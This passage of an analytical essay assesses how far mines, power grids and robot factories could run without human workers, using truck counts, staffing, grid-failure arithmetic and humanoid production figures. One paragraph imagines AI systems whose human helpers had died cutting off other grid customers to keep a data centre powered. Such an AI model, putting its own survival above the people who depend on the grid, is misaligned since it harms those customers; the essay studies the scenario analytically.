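Machines and people share the work of keeping crushers running. At BHP's iron ore operations in Western Australia, cameras over the conveyors detect oversized rocks and stray objects, and people remove them. A BHP manager told S&P Global that this had cut the time crushers stand idle by 20 per cent.

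Next, most copper mines grind the ore and separate the valuable mineral from the waste, which is called concentrating. Software controls much of the minute-by-minute operation of these plants, and operators can sit far away. Crews still have to replace worn steel linings inside the mills, along with pumps and pipes. Testing the ore takes fewer people than it used to, and Rio Tinto has a robotic laboratory for it at Gudai-Darri, its newest mine in the region.

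Assessments of "autonomous mining" most often leave out smelting and refining. The Pilbara, Australia's iron ore region, ships its ore to steelmakers overseas, so the driverless trucks and trains there deliver a material that no robot factory could use until it is made into metal. Smelters have automatic controls and cranes, but crews commonly drain the furnaces, clear blockages and rebuild the heat-resistant linings. Copper for wiring then needs further purification.

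### What 5,684 trucks amount to

The most cited figures come from GlobalData, a market research company that tracks driverless haul trucks at surface mines. The table combines the counts that Mining Technology published for 2024 and 2025 with those in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| July | World | China | Everywhere else |
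|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The world total grew by 84 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent in the second. In 2025 GlobalData expected close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, and the total passed that number more than four years early. But China accounts for about 95 per cent of the second year's increase, and the number in the rest of the world rose by only 6 per cent.

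GlobalData includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have drivers. At the Roy Hill mine in Australia, for example, the supplier had converted 78 trucks but the mine had assigned only 60 of them to driverless work, according to Construction Equipment's *Roy Hill Mine Reaches Full Autonomous Conversion* (2025). Trucks also vary in size. Skillings (2026) describes a Chinese order for 800 battery-powered trucks in the 90-tonne class, while the thousandth very large driverless truck from the Japanese maker Komatsu carries 290 tonnes. Skillings also warns against adding up manufacturers' announcements, since some give the number of trucks at work and others the number delivered or ordered.

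It's even harder to say what share of all trucks this is. ABB, an engineering company, puts the world's fleet at more than 28,000 large mining trucks in *Accelerating the electrification of heavy vehicles*, while the American workplace safety institute NIOSH has used a figure of more than 48,500 trucks over 90 tons. GlobalData's count is 20 per cent of the first figure and 12 per cent of the second, but both shares are probably too high, because many of the Chinese trucks may be too small to belong in either total. Estimates from the same company can also differ widely. GlobalData put the number of trucks, excavators, loaders and similar machines at surface mines at 170,766 for the end of 2023 and expected slow growth, but its *Global Surface Mining Equipment* gives 240,313 for the end of 2025. Mines can hardly have bought that many machines in two years, so most of the increase must come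 from a change in how GlobalData counts them.

*Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 20 November 2025) reports GlobalData's estimate that 4.2 per cent of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders were autonomous, up from less than 1 per cent in 2020. The estimate includes remote-controlled and autonomous-ready machines, so the share working without an operator was smaller. The 4.2 per cent figure has probably risen since. It would have reached about 6 per cent by July 2026 if every category had grown as fast as haul trucks and the total fleet had stayed the same size.

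Another mistake is to use the number of driverless trucks to judge how many mines are automated. Robarts reports that GlobalData found equipment of these kinds at almost 300 mines, but ten of them had 30 per cent of the machines. One coal mine in China, Baishihu, had 420 driverless trucks, or 11 per cent of the world total at the time. Doubling its fleet would have raised that total by 11 per cent without reducing the number of people needed at any other mine.

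### Who is still at Spence

BHP first monitored the driverless machines at Spence from a control room about 2 km from the pit. According to International Mining, it now does most of the monitoring from a centre in Santiago, more than 1,000 km to the south. The company's job advertisements describe work it can't do from there. One is for an operator to refuel the trucks and look after the fuel bay, inspect and calibrate trucks when they come back from maintenance, and drive machines by hand if necessary. Another is for someone to patrol the routes, check for obstacles, find equipment faults, and recalibrate the points where trucks wait and reverse.

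Contractors often change a mine's tyres, so the mine's own headcount may not include the people who do this work. Kal Tire, a large supplier with a service to sell, told Capital Equipment News (2026) that it has dedicated teams on site at every mine it serves. A truck of the kind used at Spence has six tyres, each weighing several tonnes. If a tyre lasts about a year, 33 trucks need nearly 200 a year, or about four a week. The tyres, filters, pumps and engine parts all come from factories that employ people.

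These details suggest that if everyone left Spence, hauling would stop within a day or two, because a truck this size needs refilling with diesel roughly once a day. The tyres would last longer. If those on each truck wear out at random times over the year, the average truck would lose its first after about seven weeks. So by Cotra's scale, this "fully autonomous" mine hasn't reached adequacy for any period longer than a day or two, even if the fuel and spare parts are already on site.

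BHP didn't publish a comparison of staff numbers before and after with its announcement, though one would be useful. A Chilean labour official praised the company for "80% job reconversion", but that figure doesn't show what happened to the other 20%. Mining & Quarry World reports that more than 500 workers received training. Training figures like this measure how many people had to learn to work around the machines, few of whom are controllers. At Fortescue, another Australian iron ore company, about 3,000 people had such training and just over 200 of them trained as controllers or system specialists, according to QMEB's *Driverless truck rollout complete at multiple metal mines*.

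The closest thing to a before-and-after staff count comes from Mining Area C, a BHP iron ore mine next to South Flank. In August 2026, Rauso reported in *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine* that the mine had 1,596 staff and that the last stage of truck automation might cut up to about 10 per cent of them, which would leave more than 1,430. The estimate comes from unnamed industry sources and excludes any jobs lost in earlier stages.

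Greater Nammuldi, which has about 400 people on site at any time, provides a cross-check. Putting drivers in its 50 driverless trucks would add 50 people, or 100 if the 400 includes the shift asleep in the camp. By this arithmetic, driverless trucks have cut the number of people on site by between a ninth and a fifth. But they also create some work. BHP expected up to 60 specialist jobs at South Flank to keep 41 driverless trucks running. If each truck had needed four drivers to cover all shifts, up to 60 new jobs would replace 164 old ones.

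### Testing the 99 per cent

The machines at Spence probably do more than Lee's 99 per cent of the hauling, measured in driving hours. But automating the trucks seems to cut the number of people a mine needs by a tenth or a fifth. Lee is right that somebody has to be there, but in 2026 his figure is far too high for a whole mine.

The claim is weaker as a forecast. Some of the remaining work exists only because people are around. For example, the operator in the first Spence advertisement also escorts vehicles that lack autonomous equipment, and checks that cars entering the zone have working radios and tracking. Other tasks, like refuelling, don't look especially hard for a robot. Companies have probably left them to people because a specialised machine used for only a few hours a day wouldn't pay for itself. A general-purpose robot might pay for itself, since it could also patrol the roads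 and change filters.

Mining companies in Chile still plan to rely on people. Orellana (2026) reports an industry study in which large mines there expect to need about 36,900 new workers between 2025 and 2034, 87.4 per cent of them to replace people who retire. The study is decent evidence of what employers expect, though GlobalData's truck forecast shows how quickly expectations in this industry can go out of date.

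### Why scattered sites need so many people

Suppose machines can do everything at a mine except one task, which takes an hour a day. Across 300 such mines, that is 109,500 hours of work a year. If all the work were in one place and could be queued, 55 people working 2,000 hours a year could do it.

But the mines are far apart, and the hour may come at any time of day or night. Each mine therefore needs somebody on duty around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, so it takes 4.4 people to fill one such post, and the remaining workforce is

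number of sites × posts per site × 4.4

For 300 mines with one post each, this gives about 1,300 people, 24 times as many as the work itself requires. If each mine needs an electrician, a mechanic and three other specialists, the total rises to 6,600. An AI production stack with 10,000 sites of all kinds (an invented number) and five posts at each would need 220,000 people. Cotra and Lee also discussed logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces, jobs whose sites are even more spread out.

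Under this formula, staff numbers are an awkward measure of progress. If better machines cut the task from an hour a day to six minutes, each mine still needs its 4.4 people. That number falls only when machines take over the last task that requires a particular post. The remaining workforce could therefore stay nearly flat for years while the machines improve, and then drop quickly.

The number of people needed could fall sooner. The stack might need only the largest mines. If a stopped truck can wait a day, one travelling crew could look after ten mines, which would reduce the 1,300 people to 130. The Pilbara would suit this, since Rio Tinto has 17 mines there and already flies its workers in. Robots could also stand by at each site as people do now. More sites would then require more robots rather than more people, and a robot that waits 23 hours a day costs money but needs no wages or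 bed. Lee expects the opposite for a long time, with companies automating 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hiring someone for the rest, and then expanding the whole operation. The number of people could then rise even as each of them produced far more.

All of this concerns existing mines, but machines would also have to open new ones, because ore runs out and a growing industry needs more of it. According to the Western Australian Government's *Renewables to power Rio Tinto's most technology advanced iron ore mine*, the Gudai-Darri iron ore mine, which opened with driverless trucks, trains and drills, took 14 million hours of work to build, or 7,000 people working for a year. Rio Tinto expects the mine's 83,000 solar panels to supply about a third of its electricity, so the rest has to come from power plants elsewhere.

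## Checking how far power plants and grids run without people

Gudai-Darri's solar panels supply about a third of the mine's electricity, and power plants elsewhere supply the rest. A modern power plant can look even emptier than a driverless mine, mostly because machines took over its minute-to-minute operation decades ago. People still do most of the maintenance, repair the grid after faults, and build new capacity.

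A grid's supply must match demand from minute to minute. When demand rises, the turbines slow slightly, and automatic controllers called governors respond within seconds by letting in more steam, gas or water. Software then adjusts the output of individual plants and plans which ones should run the next day. Human operators supervise and take over when something unusual happens.

The other three jobs require physical work, and staff counts give some idea of how many people do it. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 161,100 people working for private American electricity generators in December 2025. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* cites a federal survey's count of 919,000 jobs in power generation that year. The second count is nearly six times the first, mainly because it includes people who build plants and supply equipment for them. Another 1.5 million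 people worked in transmission, distribution and storage, which includes gas pipelines as well as power lines. Worldwide, more than 7 million people, a third of the power sector's workforce, worked in construction and installation in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Batteries International.

A shrinking workforce is weak evidence of automation. American generators employed 197,500 people in January 2000, over a fifth more than now, but the Bureau links much of the decline to coal and nuclear closures and more efficient gas plants. NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* mentions automation as part of the background to the 2025 job losses, but most of the generation jobs lost that year were in solar, which the Trump administration was discouraging.

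### An unstaffed control room is not an unstaffed plant

Many hydro stations and small gas plants, and most wind and solar farms, have no operator on site, because one distant control centre can run dozens of them. But a large wind farm with no control room may still have technicians on site most weekdays. The lack of an operator therefore doesn't show that a plant runs without people, just as an empty cab at a mine doesn't show that the vehicle drives itself.

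The site's visitor log is a better guide to how long a plant can run alone. An assessor can add up the hours people spent at the plant last year and find the longest gap between visits during which it kept its full output. That gap is a lower bound. Owners rarely test how much longer the plant could run, because they would have to let something break.

The types of plant differ a great deal in what would end such a gap.

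| Plant | Fuel supply | Work that needs people on site |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Trains or barges, with a stockpile in the yard | Moving coal to the conveyors, clearing blockages, removing ash |
| Gas | Pipeline, usually with little storage at the plant | Fixing failed starts, overhauling turbines |
| Nuclear | New fuel every 18 to 24 months | Staffing the control room, safety tests, refuelling |
| Hydro | River or reservoir | Clearing debris from intakes, servicing gates |
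| Wind | None | Repairing faults inside the tower, regular servicing |
| Solar | None | Replacing failed inverters, cutting vegetation, cleaning |

(An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that grids use.)

Coal plants need people soonest, because moving and burning a solid fuel jams and wears out machinery every day. Nuclear plants need many staff, though they use very little fuel. The Bureau's figures give an average of 192 jobs per nuclear establishment, the most of any type of generation. That average probably understates the staff of a working plant, which is often several hundred, because an "establishment" can also be a small office.

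Comparing plants by jobs per unit of output can be very misleading. MyChesCo reports how many jobs each technology gained or lost in 2025, both as a number and as a percentage, so we can estimate rough totals. The table compares these totals with rounded figures for annual American output in terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours).

| Source | Jobs, 2025 (rough) | Output (TWh a year, rough) | Jobs per TWh |
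|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 60,000 | 800 | 75 |
| Coal | 60,000 | 700 | 85 |
| Wind | 130,000 | 450 | 290 |
| Solar | 360,000 | 400 | 900 |

The job totals could be off by a third because the percentages are rounded. That could reverse the order of nuclear and coal, but wind would still be well above both, and solar well above wind. Most of the solar jobs must be in supplying and installing new panels, because the Bureau counted only 86,300 people at all private generators that don't burn fossil fuels, including nuclear plants. Hardly anyone was building reactors, which helps explain why solar seems to need twelve times as many people as nuclear.

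The Bureau's narrower count gives about 30 jobs per TWh for fossil fuel plants and about 48 for all other plants combined. These figures are better but still crude, because they leave out publicly owned plants, such as the big federal dams, and group solar farms with nuclear reactors. A proper comparison would need the hours worked on site per TWh for each type of plant, including contractors' hours.

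Building solar farms fast also creates lasting maintenance work. In Australia, RACE for 2030's *The Australian Electricity Workforce for the 2024 Integrated System Plan* (2024) projected that electricity employment would have to double to 66,300 by 2029 under the scenario the industry thinks most likely. Most of the new jobs will be in renewable energy, and operation and maintenance will account for 65 per cent of the workforce by 2033, according to ECD Online's *Electricity sector jobs forecast to double by 2029* (2024). These forecasts seem to assume that people will do the work much as they do now.

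### Robots on the building site and the power line

Solar construction offers the clearest measurements of what robots can do. At Bellefield in California, the power company AES is building 1,000 megawatts of solar panels and 1,000 megawatts of batteries, partly to supply Amazon's data centres. AES's subsidiary Maximo makes a robot that drives between the rows on tracks and lifts panels into place with an arm. Four robots worked in parallel on a 100-megawatt section. According to company results reported in Robotics & Automation News (2026), each robot could place more than one panel a minute, and crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly twice the usual rate.

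We can also use those figures to estimate roughly how many people work with each robot. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* gives Maximo's promised output as 400 to 500 panels per shift. If one robot installs that many in eight hours, it installs 50 to 63 panels an hour, and at 24 per person it must have a crew of two or three. So the robot halves the labour in one step of the work. Other steps include setting the steel posts, connecting the cables and testing the circuits. Even at Bellefield, Oitzman reports, Maximo was building only about 15 per cent of the second phase.

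An AES executive told The Robot Report that the American industry installs about 15,000 solar panels an hour, which comes to 131 million a year if that is an average over every hour of the year. A robot that places 450 panels a shift, 250 shifts a year, would place 112,500, so only about 1,200 robots could place them all. They would still need 2,400 to 3,600 people working beside them on each shift, as well as everyone who does the other installation steps.

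Repair is less automated. Drones photograph power lines and solar farms, and walking robots patrol some substations and read gauges. They save people a lot of walking and climbing, but when a drone finds a cracked insulator, a crew usually has to replace it. Some utilities have robots for work on live lines, with mechanical arms that are raised from an insulated truck to hold or connect the wires. A crew still has to drive the truck to the right pole, set it up, and deal with any storm damage to the road. In nuclear plants, remote-controlled machines inspect reactor vessels and the thin tubes of steam generators, typically while the reactor is shut down and after workers have installed the equipment.

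Fukushima Daiichi, the wrecked Japanese nuclear plant, shows how slow the hardest work of this kind can be. In November 2024 and April 2025, a remote-controlled device like a telescopic fishing rod took samples of melted fuel. Together they weighed less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel. The first attempt was halted before it really started because workers had lined up the device's push pipes in the wrong order.

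RiEnergia, also drawing on the IEA, reports that many countries are already short of electricians, pipefitters and line workers, among other trades. The shortage gives companies a strong reason to buy repair robots as soon as good ones exist. It also suggests that good ones don't exist yet, at least at a price companies will pay.

### A regional grid with nobody at work

The question is how long a regional grid would keep supplying homes and data centres if everyone who works for it stayed away, including plant staff, control-room operators, line crews and fuel suppliers. The Straight Dope's popular column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* sensibly splits this into how long each plant can run unattended and how many plants can fail before the whole grid does. National Geographic expects the system to stop quickly because people do certain routine tasks. Neither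 is an engineering study, and the answer must vary with the season, the weather and the mix of plants, so an estimate in hours or days is of little use unless it specifies all three.

The order of events is easier to work out than the timing. Coal plants would probably stop first, as their conveyors emptied or jammed. Gas plants could run as long as the pipelines stayed pressurized, but some pipeline compressors run on electricity, so a power cut there could stop fuel from reaching other plants. Reactors have plenty of fuel, but their protection systems shut them down after certain disturbances, and nobody would be there to restart them. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, so it would also be a danger. Hydro, wind and solar plants could keep running, though they too disconnect to protect themselves if the grid's voltage or frequency strays too far from normal.

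Each power plant that stops makes the next failure more likely, as the Texas winter storm of February 2021 showed. Demand rose as the cold disabled power plants, and the remaining generators slowed under the load. Crump (2022), in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*, recounts that the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4 before operators could disconnect enough customers. If the frequency stays low for too long, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and it falls further. Automatic switches can also disconnect customers in blocks, but they follow a pattern engineers set in advance, and they don't bring power plants back online.

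Meanwhile, broken lines would accumulate. When a branch touches a wire, a circuit breaker cuts the power and usually tries again shortly afterwards. If the branch is still there, the breaker stays open until somebody clears the line. A hypothetical grid with 1,000 lines, each having one lasting fault every five years on average, would have about 200 lasting faults a year.

| Situation | Lines out of service |
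|---|---|
| Crews repair each fault in two days | About 1 at any time |
| No crews, after 30 days | About 16 |
| No crews, after 90 days | About 48 |

The lines fail at the same rate as before, but no one responds to the faults. Operators normally plan for the loss of any one major line or plant, and after a loss they adjust the power flows so that the grid can survive another. In this example, the second fault occurs within four days on average. Without repairs or adjusted flows, a later fault could overload the lines around it and set off a cascade. A real grid might last longer if its early faults fell on minor lines, or fail much sooner in a storm.

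Restarting a grid after a total blackout is much harder than keeping it running, because most large power stations need outside electricity for their pumps, fans and controls. Operators begin with the few stations that can start by themselves, often hydro plants or small turbines with batteries or diesel engines. They use one of these to energise a line to a bigger station, start that station, connect some customers to give it a steady load, and move on to the next. Connecting too many customers at once would lower the frequency and black out the section again. The Texas Tribune (2021) describes the work as slow and delicate, and says a mistake can cause further damage.

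Dependence on telecommunications makes a blackout harder to recover from. *The consequences of large-scale blackouts* points out that the grid needs telecommunications to coordinate its parts, and telecommunications need the grid. The longer a blackout lasts, the more backup batteries run flat, including those that operate switches at substations, and someone then has to go to the substation. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators restored most of the supply by early the next morning. They had trained staff, hydro stations that could start without power from the grid, and live connections to France and Morocco. An abandoned grid would lack the staff, and might also have no working grid next to it to supply power.

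AI software could take over the control room, plan a restart and perhaps manage power flows better than people do, but it couldn't remove a branch from a power line without robots. Cotra's "creative solution" for AI systems whose human helpers had died might be to give up most of the grid. They would need only enough power for themselves, so they could disconnect every other customer and keep one dam running for one data centre. Assessors therefore can't use an estimate of how long the grid would last as an estimate for a particular group of AI systems, which could last much longer.

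### Why solar panels suit machines best

The easiest place to try this would be a site with its own solar panels and batteries. National Geographic similarly expects human communities with small independent grids to fare best, because these grids need little human control. Solar panels burn no fuel and, in their simplest mounting, have no moving parts. A solar farm has huge numbers of identical panels, so losing one hardly matters and a single repair routine covers nearly all of them. A gas turbine, by contrast, has blades that spin in gas hotter than their melting point, and one broken blade can stop the machine.

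Replacing solar panels as they wear out is light work. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kWh a year. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) assumes that each kilowatt of panels on a Central European roof yields 1,000 kWh a year and that panels last 30 years. At that yield, the data centre needs 876 megawatts of panels, or 1.75 million panels of 500 watts each. Replacing one in thirty every year means about 160 a day, less than half of what one Maximo robot places in a shift.

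This yearly balance ignores battery losses and, more seriously, winter, when a site in Central Europe would need far more panels or months of storage. A desert site would avoid most of that problem and need perhaps half as many panels. Inverters would need more attention, since Stucki puts their lifetime at only 15 years and they contain chips.

Making the panels is much harder than putting them up, because the silicon cells need a chemical industry. Silicon makes up only 2.7 per cent of the mass of a typical panel described in Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), compared with 80 per cent for glass and the aluminium frame. Stucki's inventory for one common way of making a square metre of cells lists 121 kg of water, 0.7 kg of liquid nitrogen, 0.4 kg of hydrogen peroxide, 0.2 kg of hydrogen fluoride and 17 kWh of electricity. It also lists less than a gram of the compounds that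 supply boron and phosphorus, the elements that Lackner and Wendt's desert robots had no process to extract. According to Fraunhofer ISE, Chinese companies control more than 95 per cent of the market for the silicon ingots and wafers used to make cells, so even most countries don't have closure for solar panels today.

Solar power is still the best candidate for copying. The hardest parts to make are small and light, and a factory makes the same ones over and over. A nuclear reactor needs steel forgings of several hundred tonnes that only a few plants in the world can produce. Battery factories also make the same parts repeatedly, but batteries require additional mines and refineries.

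### What energy payback leaves out

Energy payback time is how long a solar installation takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) puts it at about one year, depending on location, against a working life of about 20 years. For the same type of Chinese-made panel, pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gave 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

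Sunshine explains only part of the range in payback times. The calculation counts each unit of solar electricity as the fuel the local grid would have burned to produce it, so payback looks faster where power stations are less efficient. Fraunhofer ISE assumed a grid that turns 35 per cent of its fuel energy into electricity for its comparison of past studies. That is reasonable for a country replacing coal with solar, but in a robot industry that ran only on its own panels, solar electricity would not be replacing any fuel.

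Suppose a set of solar panels produces 1,000 kWh a year. At 35 per cent efficiency, that counts as 2,857 kWh of fuel, so a payback time of one year means that manufacturing used 2,857 kWh of fuel. If all of that fuel went into power stations, the factories received 1,000 kWh of electricity, which the panels could replace in one year. If the factories burned all of it for heat, to melt glass and refine metals, electric heaters replacing it would need about 2,857 kWh of electricity, and payback would take nearly three years. The real figure lies in between, because making panels takes both electricity and heat, and better electric furnaces would lower it.

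The usual figure also leaves out storage. pv magazine's *IEA-PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment of PV Systems* (2024) describes an IEA calculation that covers the panels, cabling, mounting, inverter and installation of a rooftop system, but no battery. If the system above had 2 kWh of battery for the night, and each kWh took 300 kWh of fuel to make (an assumed figure), the battery would add 600 kWh, or about a fifth. Recent data for a better estimate are hard to find. In *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems*, Götz, Deuber and colleagues (2026) updated the data for silicon panels using 83 factories but kept older data for lithium-ion batteries. They also warn that the factories may be cleaner than average, because the data come from French tenders that reward low carbon emissions.

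The figure also leaves out the robots that would install and repair the panels, the machines that would build those robots, and the extra panels that would be needed in winter. Even a correct payback time wouldn't be enough to calculate how fast electricity supply could double, because that also depends on how fast the factories can grow.

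## Checking whether robots can build and repair robots

People or machines have to build the robots that install solar panels and service mining trucks, and replace them when they wear out. In 2026 several companies opened factories where robots are supposed to do part of this work. The factories mostly make humanoids, which have roughly human proportions so that they can use the same tools, shelves and doors as people.

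### What the robots do in the new factories

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of industrial humanoids, opened its plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 with the slogan "robots building robots". *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the work is divided. UBTECH's Cruzr robots unload pallets, stack boxes, carry materials and feed the line, and they can handle misplaced boxes. Final assembly relies on other equipment, including lifting aids, driverless carts, rotating work tables and robot arms that can work next to people. Each humanoid has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, which a dedicated system supplies and tightens. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that human workers still do some of the precision assembly and that the Cruzr robots move on wheels. The plant seems to make the two-legged Walker robots but not use them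 as workers.

UBTECH hasn't disclosed how much of the work its robots do by themselves, as the Latvian news site Mixnews points out. Its published design figures are one finished robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. Each robot takes much longer than ten minutes to make, since testing alone takes over four hours, according to Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți*. At full pace, at least 24 robots would therefore be in testing at any moment. At one every ten minutes, 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. Running day and night, the same line could make more than 50,000 a year if it had enough parts and buyers.

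These figures describe what the line could do. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), and the new line could make that many in 23 shifts. Capacity and output can be very far apart in this industry. The American company Agility Robotics has a factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put its actual output at 150 to 500. (They wrote the report for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

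The American-Norwegian company 1X makes more of its own parts at its factory in Hayward, California. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes special-purpose machines that turn spools of copper into motors, and the factory had made 17,000 motors by the end of April 2026. 1X also makes the hands, battery packs and many of the sensors for its NEO humanoid, while the main computer comes from Nvidia. More than 200 people work at the site. Early NEOs bring parts to the assembly technicians and do basic warehouse jobs, which also gives 1X data for training the robots. The company doesn't say what share of the work they do, and it lists building robots among NEO's long-term tasks.

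The company's video fits this description. According to TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux*, it shows robots carrying, sorting and collecting parts while a large human workforce does the assembly. 1X is also the factory's first customer. Oitzman (2026), in *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility*, reports that the early output goes to the company's research and to tests in employees' homes.

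XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, started a production line for its IRON humanoid in September 2026. XPENG (2026) says that more than 80 per cent of the core processes are automated. That would be an advance, since the industry has mostly relied on small batches and semi-manual assembly, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). But a share of core processes can't be converted into a share of the labour. The automation needn't involve humanoids either, and XPeng plans to use its first IRONs to greet customers and carry small items in its car showrooms and business parks.

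XPeng's robot project still relies heavily on people. Nearly 10,000 staff from the company's car division were supporting it by November, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). The robot, IRON, shares over 85 per cent of its supply chain with XPeng's cars, CleanTechnica (2026) reports. This makes it cheaper to produce, but also dependent on most of the people who make car parts.

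FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robot arms, has used its own arms to build more of them for decades. According to a widely repeated magazine report from 2003, its robots built about 50 others a day and could run unattended for up to 30 days. At 50 a day, FANUC would have made about 18,000 robots a year, more than the world's output of humanoids in 2025. The 30-day figure is more informative than the percentage of processes that are automated, because it measures how long the machines could run without people. But the factory would still need a stock of parts at the start, and people to come back to do the maintenance and restock the parts. FANUC has long bought precision gearboxes from specialist suppliers, for example.

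The history of robot arms suggests that using robots to help build robots does not by itself make production grow quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 arms in 2025 and that production was doubling only about every eight years. Robots helped to build robots throughout this growth, but they did only some of the steps, and customers' orders determined how fast production grew.

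### How many humanoids there are

Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025, with production doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend much, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They estimate 81,000 four-legged robots, doubling every ten months, and trust that trend more because customers use them for inspection and security.

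Newer counts show that growth has continued, though perhaps more slowly. Companies shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026). They shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That nine-month total is more than double the total for all of 2025. If production had kept doubling every six months, however, the 2026 total would be about 64,000, which would require another 26,000 in the last quarter. The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months.

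One quarter isn't enough to establish a slowdown, and the counts don't match exactly. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts Chinese shipments in 2025 at 14,400, about 80 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 18,000 rather than 16,000. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the Chinese share above 97 per cent for the first half of 2026. Such a large rise within a year probably comes partly from different definitions of a humanoid.

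How the robots are used matters more. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots working as guides and receptionists in places such as theme parks and shops, and says that manufacturing and warehouse uses are still at the proof-of-concept stage. One group of Chinese theme parks expects to have about 1,000 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, by the end of the year. Estimates of the factory robot workforce based on shipments will therefore be much too high.

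### Why gearboxes limit production

Most of a humanoid's parts are already plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year and tens of billions of bearings, so even a million humanoids would hardly affect those markets. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output of each type by the number a fairly simple humanoid needs.

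| Type of reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists, fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Manufacturers could therefore build at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times 2025 production. The next parts to run out would be high-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) and torque sensors, at 1.25 million humanoids. There would be enough servo motors for about 4.5 million.

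The calculation assumes that humanoids get the entire world supply of reducers, but other machines need them too. If each of the 570,000 robot arms made in 2025 took two cycloidal reducers (an assumed number), they would use 1.14 million of the 2 million. The rest would be enough for only 215,000 humanoids. More dexterous hands would reduce that number further, because each additional powered joint may need its own small reducer. Denain and Rivière think that complex hands could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more.

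Reducers need not remain a limit. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres but don't need clean rooms, so reducer plants are far easier to set up than chip plants. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans. If demand suddenly rose, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase would be plausible.

Their scenario for 2030 begins with such a rise in demand. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that buyers realise this at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 then goes into building factories, which takes 6 to 9 months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. They think that by the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Extrapolating from past surges,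 such as American aircraft production in the Second World War, gave them 10 to 30 million. They consider their lower estimates more realistic because those allow for the time needed to build plants and make reducers.

The scenario assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, not counting suppliers' staff. They expect robots that build robots to speed up production only after the first few waves, and they leave that effect out of their figures. The figures are therefore a forecast of how many robots people could make if the robots were good enough to be worth buying. They are not evidence that robots will reproduce themselves by 2030, although a few million capable robots would be a very large starting stock for self-replication.

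### Hands and touch

The dispute over whether robots will be good enough is partly about hands. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that current humanoids have the sensing they need. As Clara Collier summarises his argument in the discussion between Cotra and Lee, human touch is so sophisticated that engineers don't have the sensors to collect the right training data. A film of somebody plugging in a connector records where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when the plug starts to slip, and more film of the same kind won't supply that information. People depend on touch more than they notice, and someone with numb fingertips will struggle to strike a match even with good eyes and muscles.

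Ajeya Cotra thinks control is more likely to be the main limit. Humanoids already have arms, legs and cameras, and she suspects they do little useful work more because of bad "brains" than bad bodies. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Collier mentions a related reply, that robots can use senses people lack. Self-driving cars make up for poor vision with lidar and radar, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

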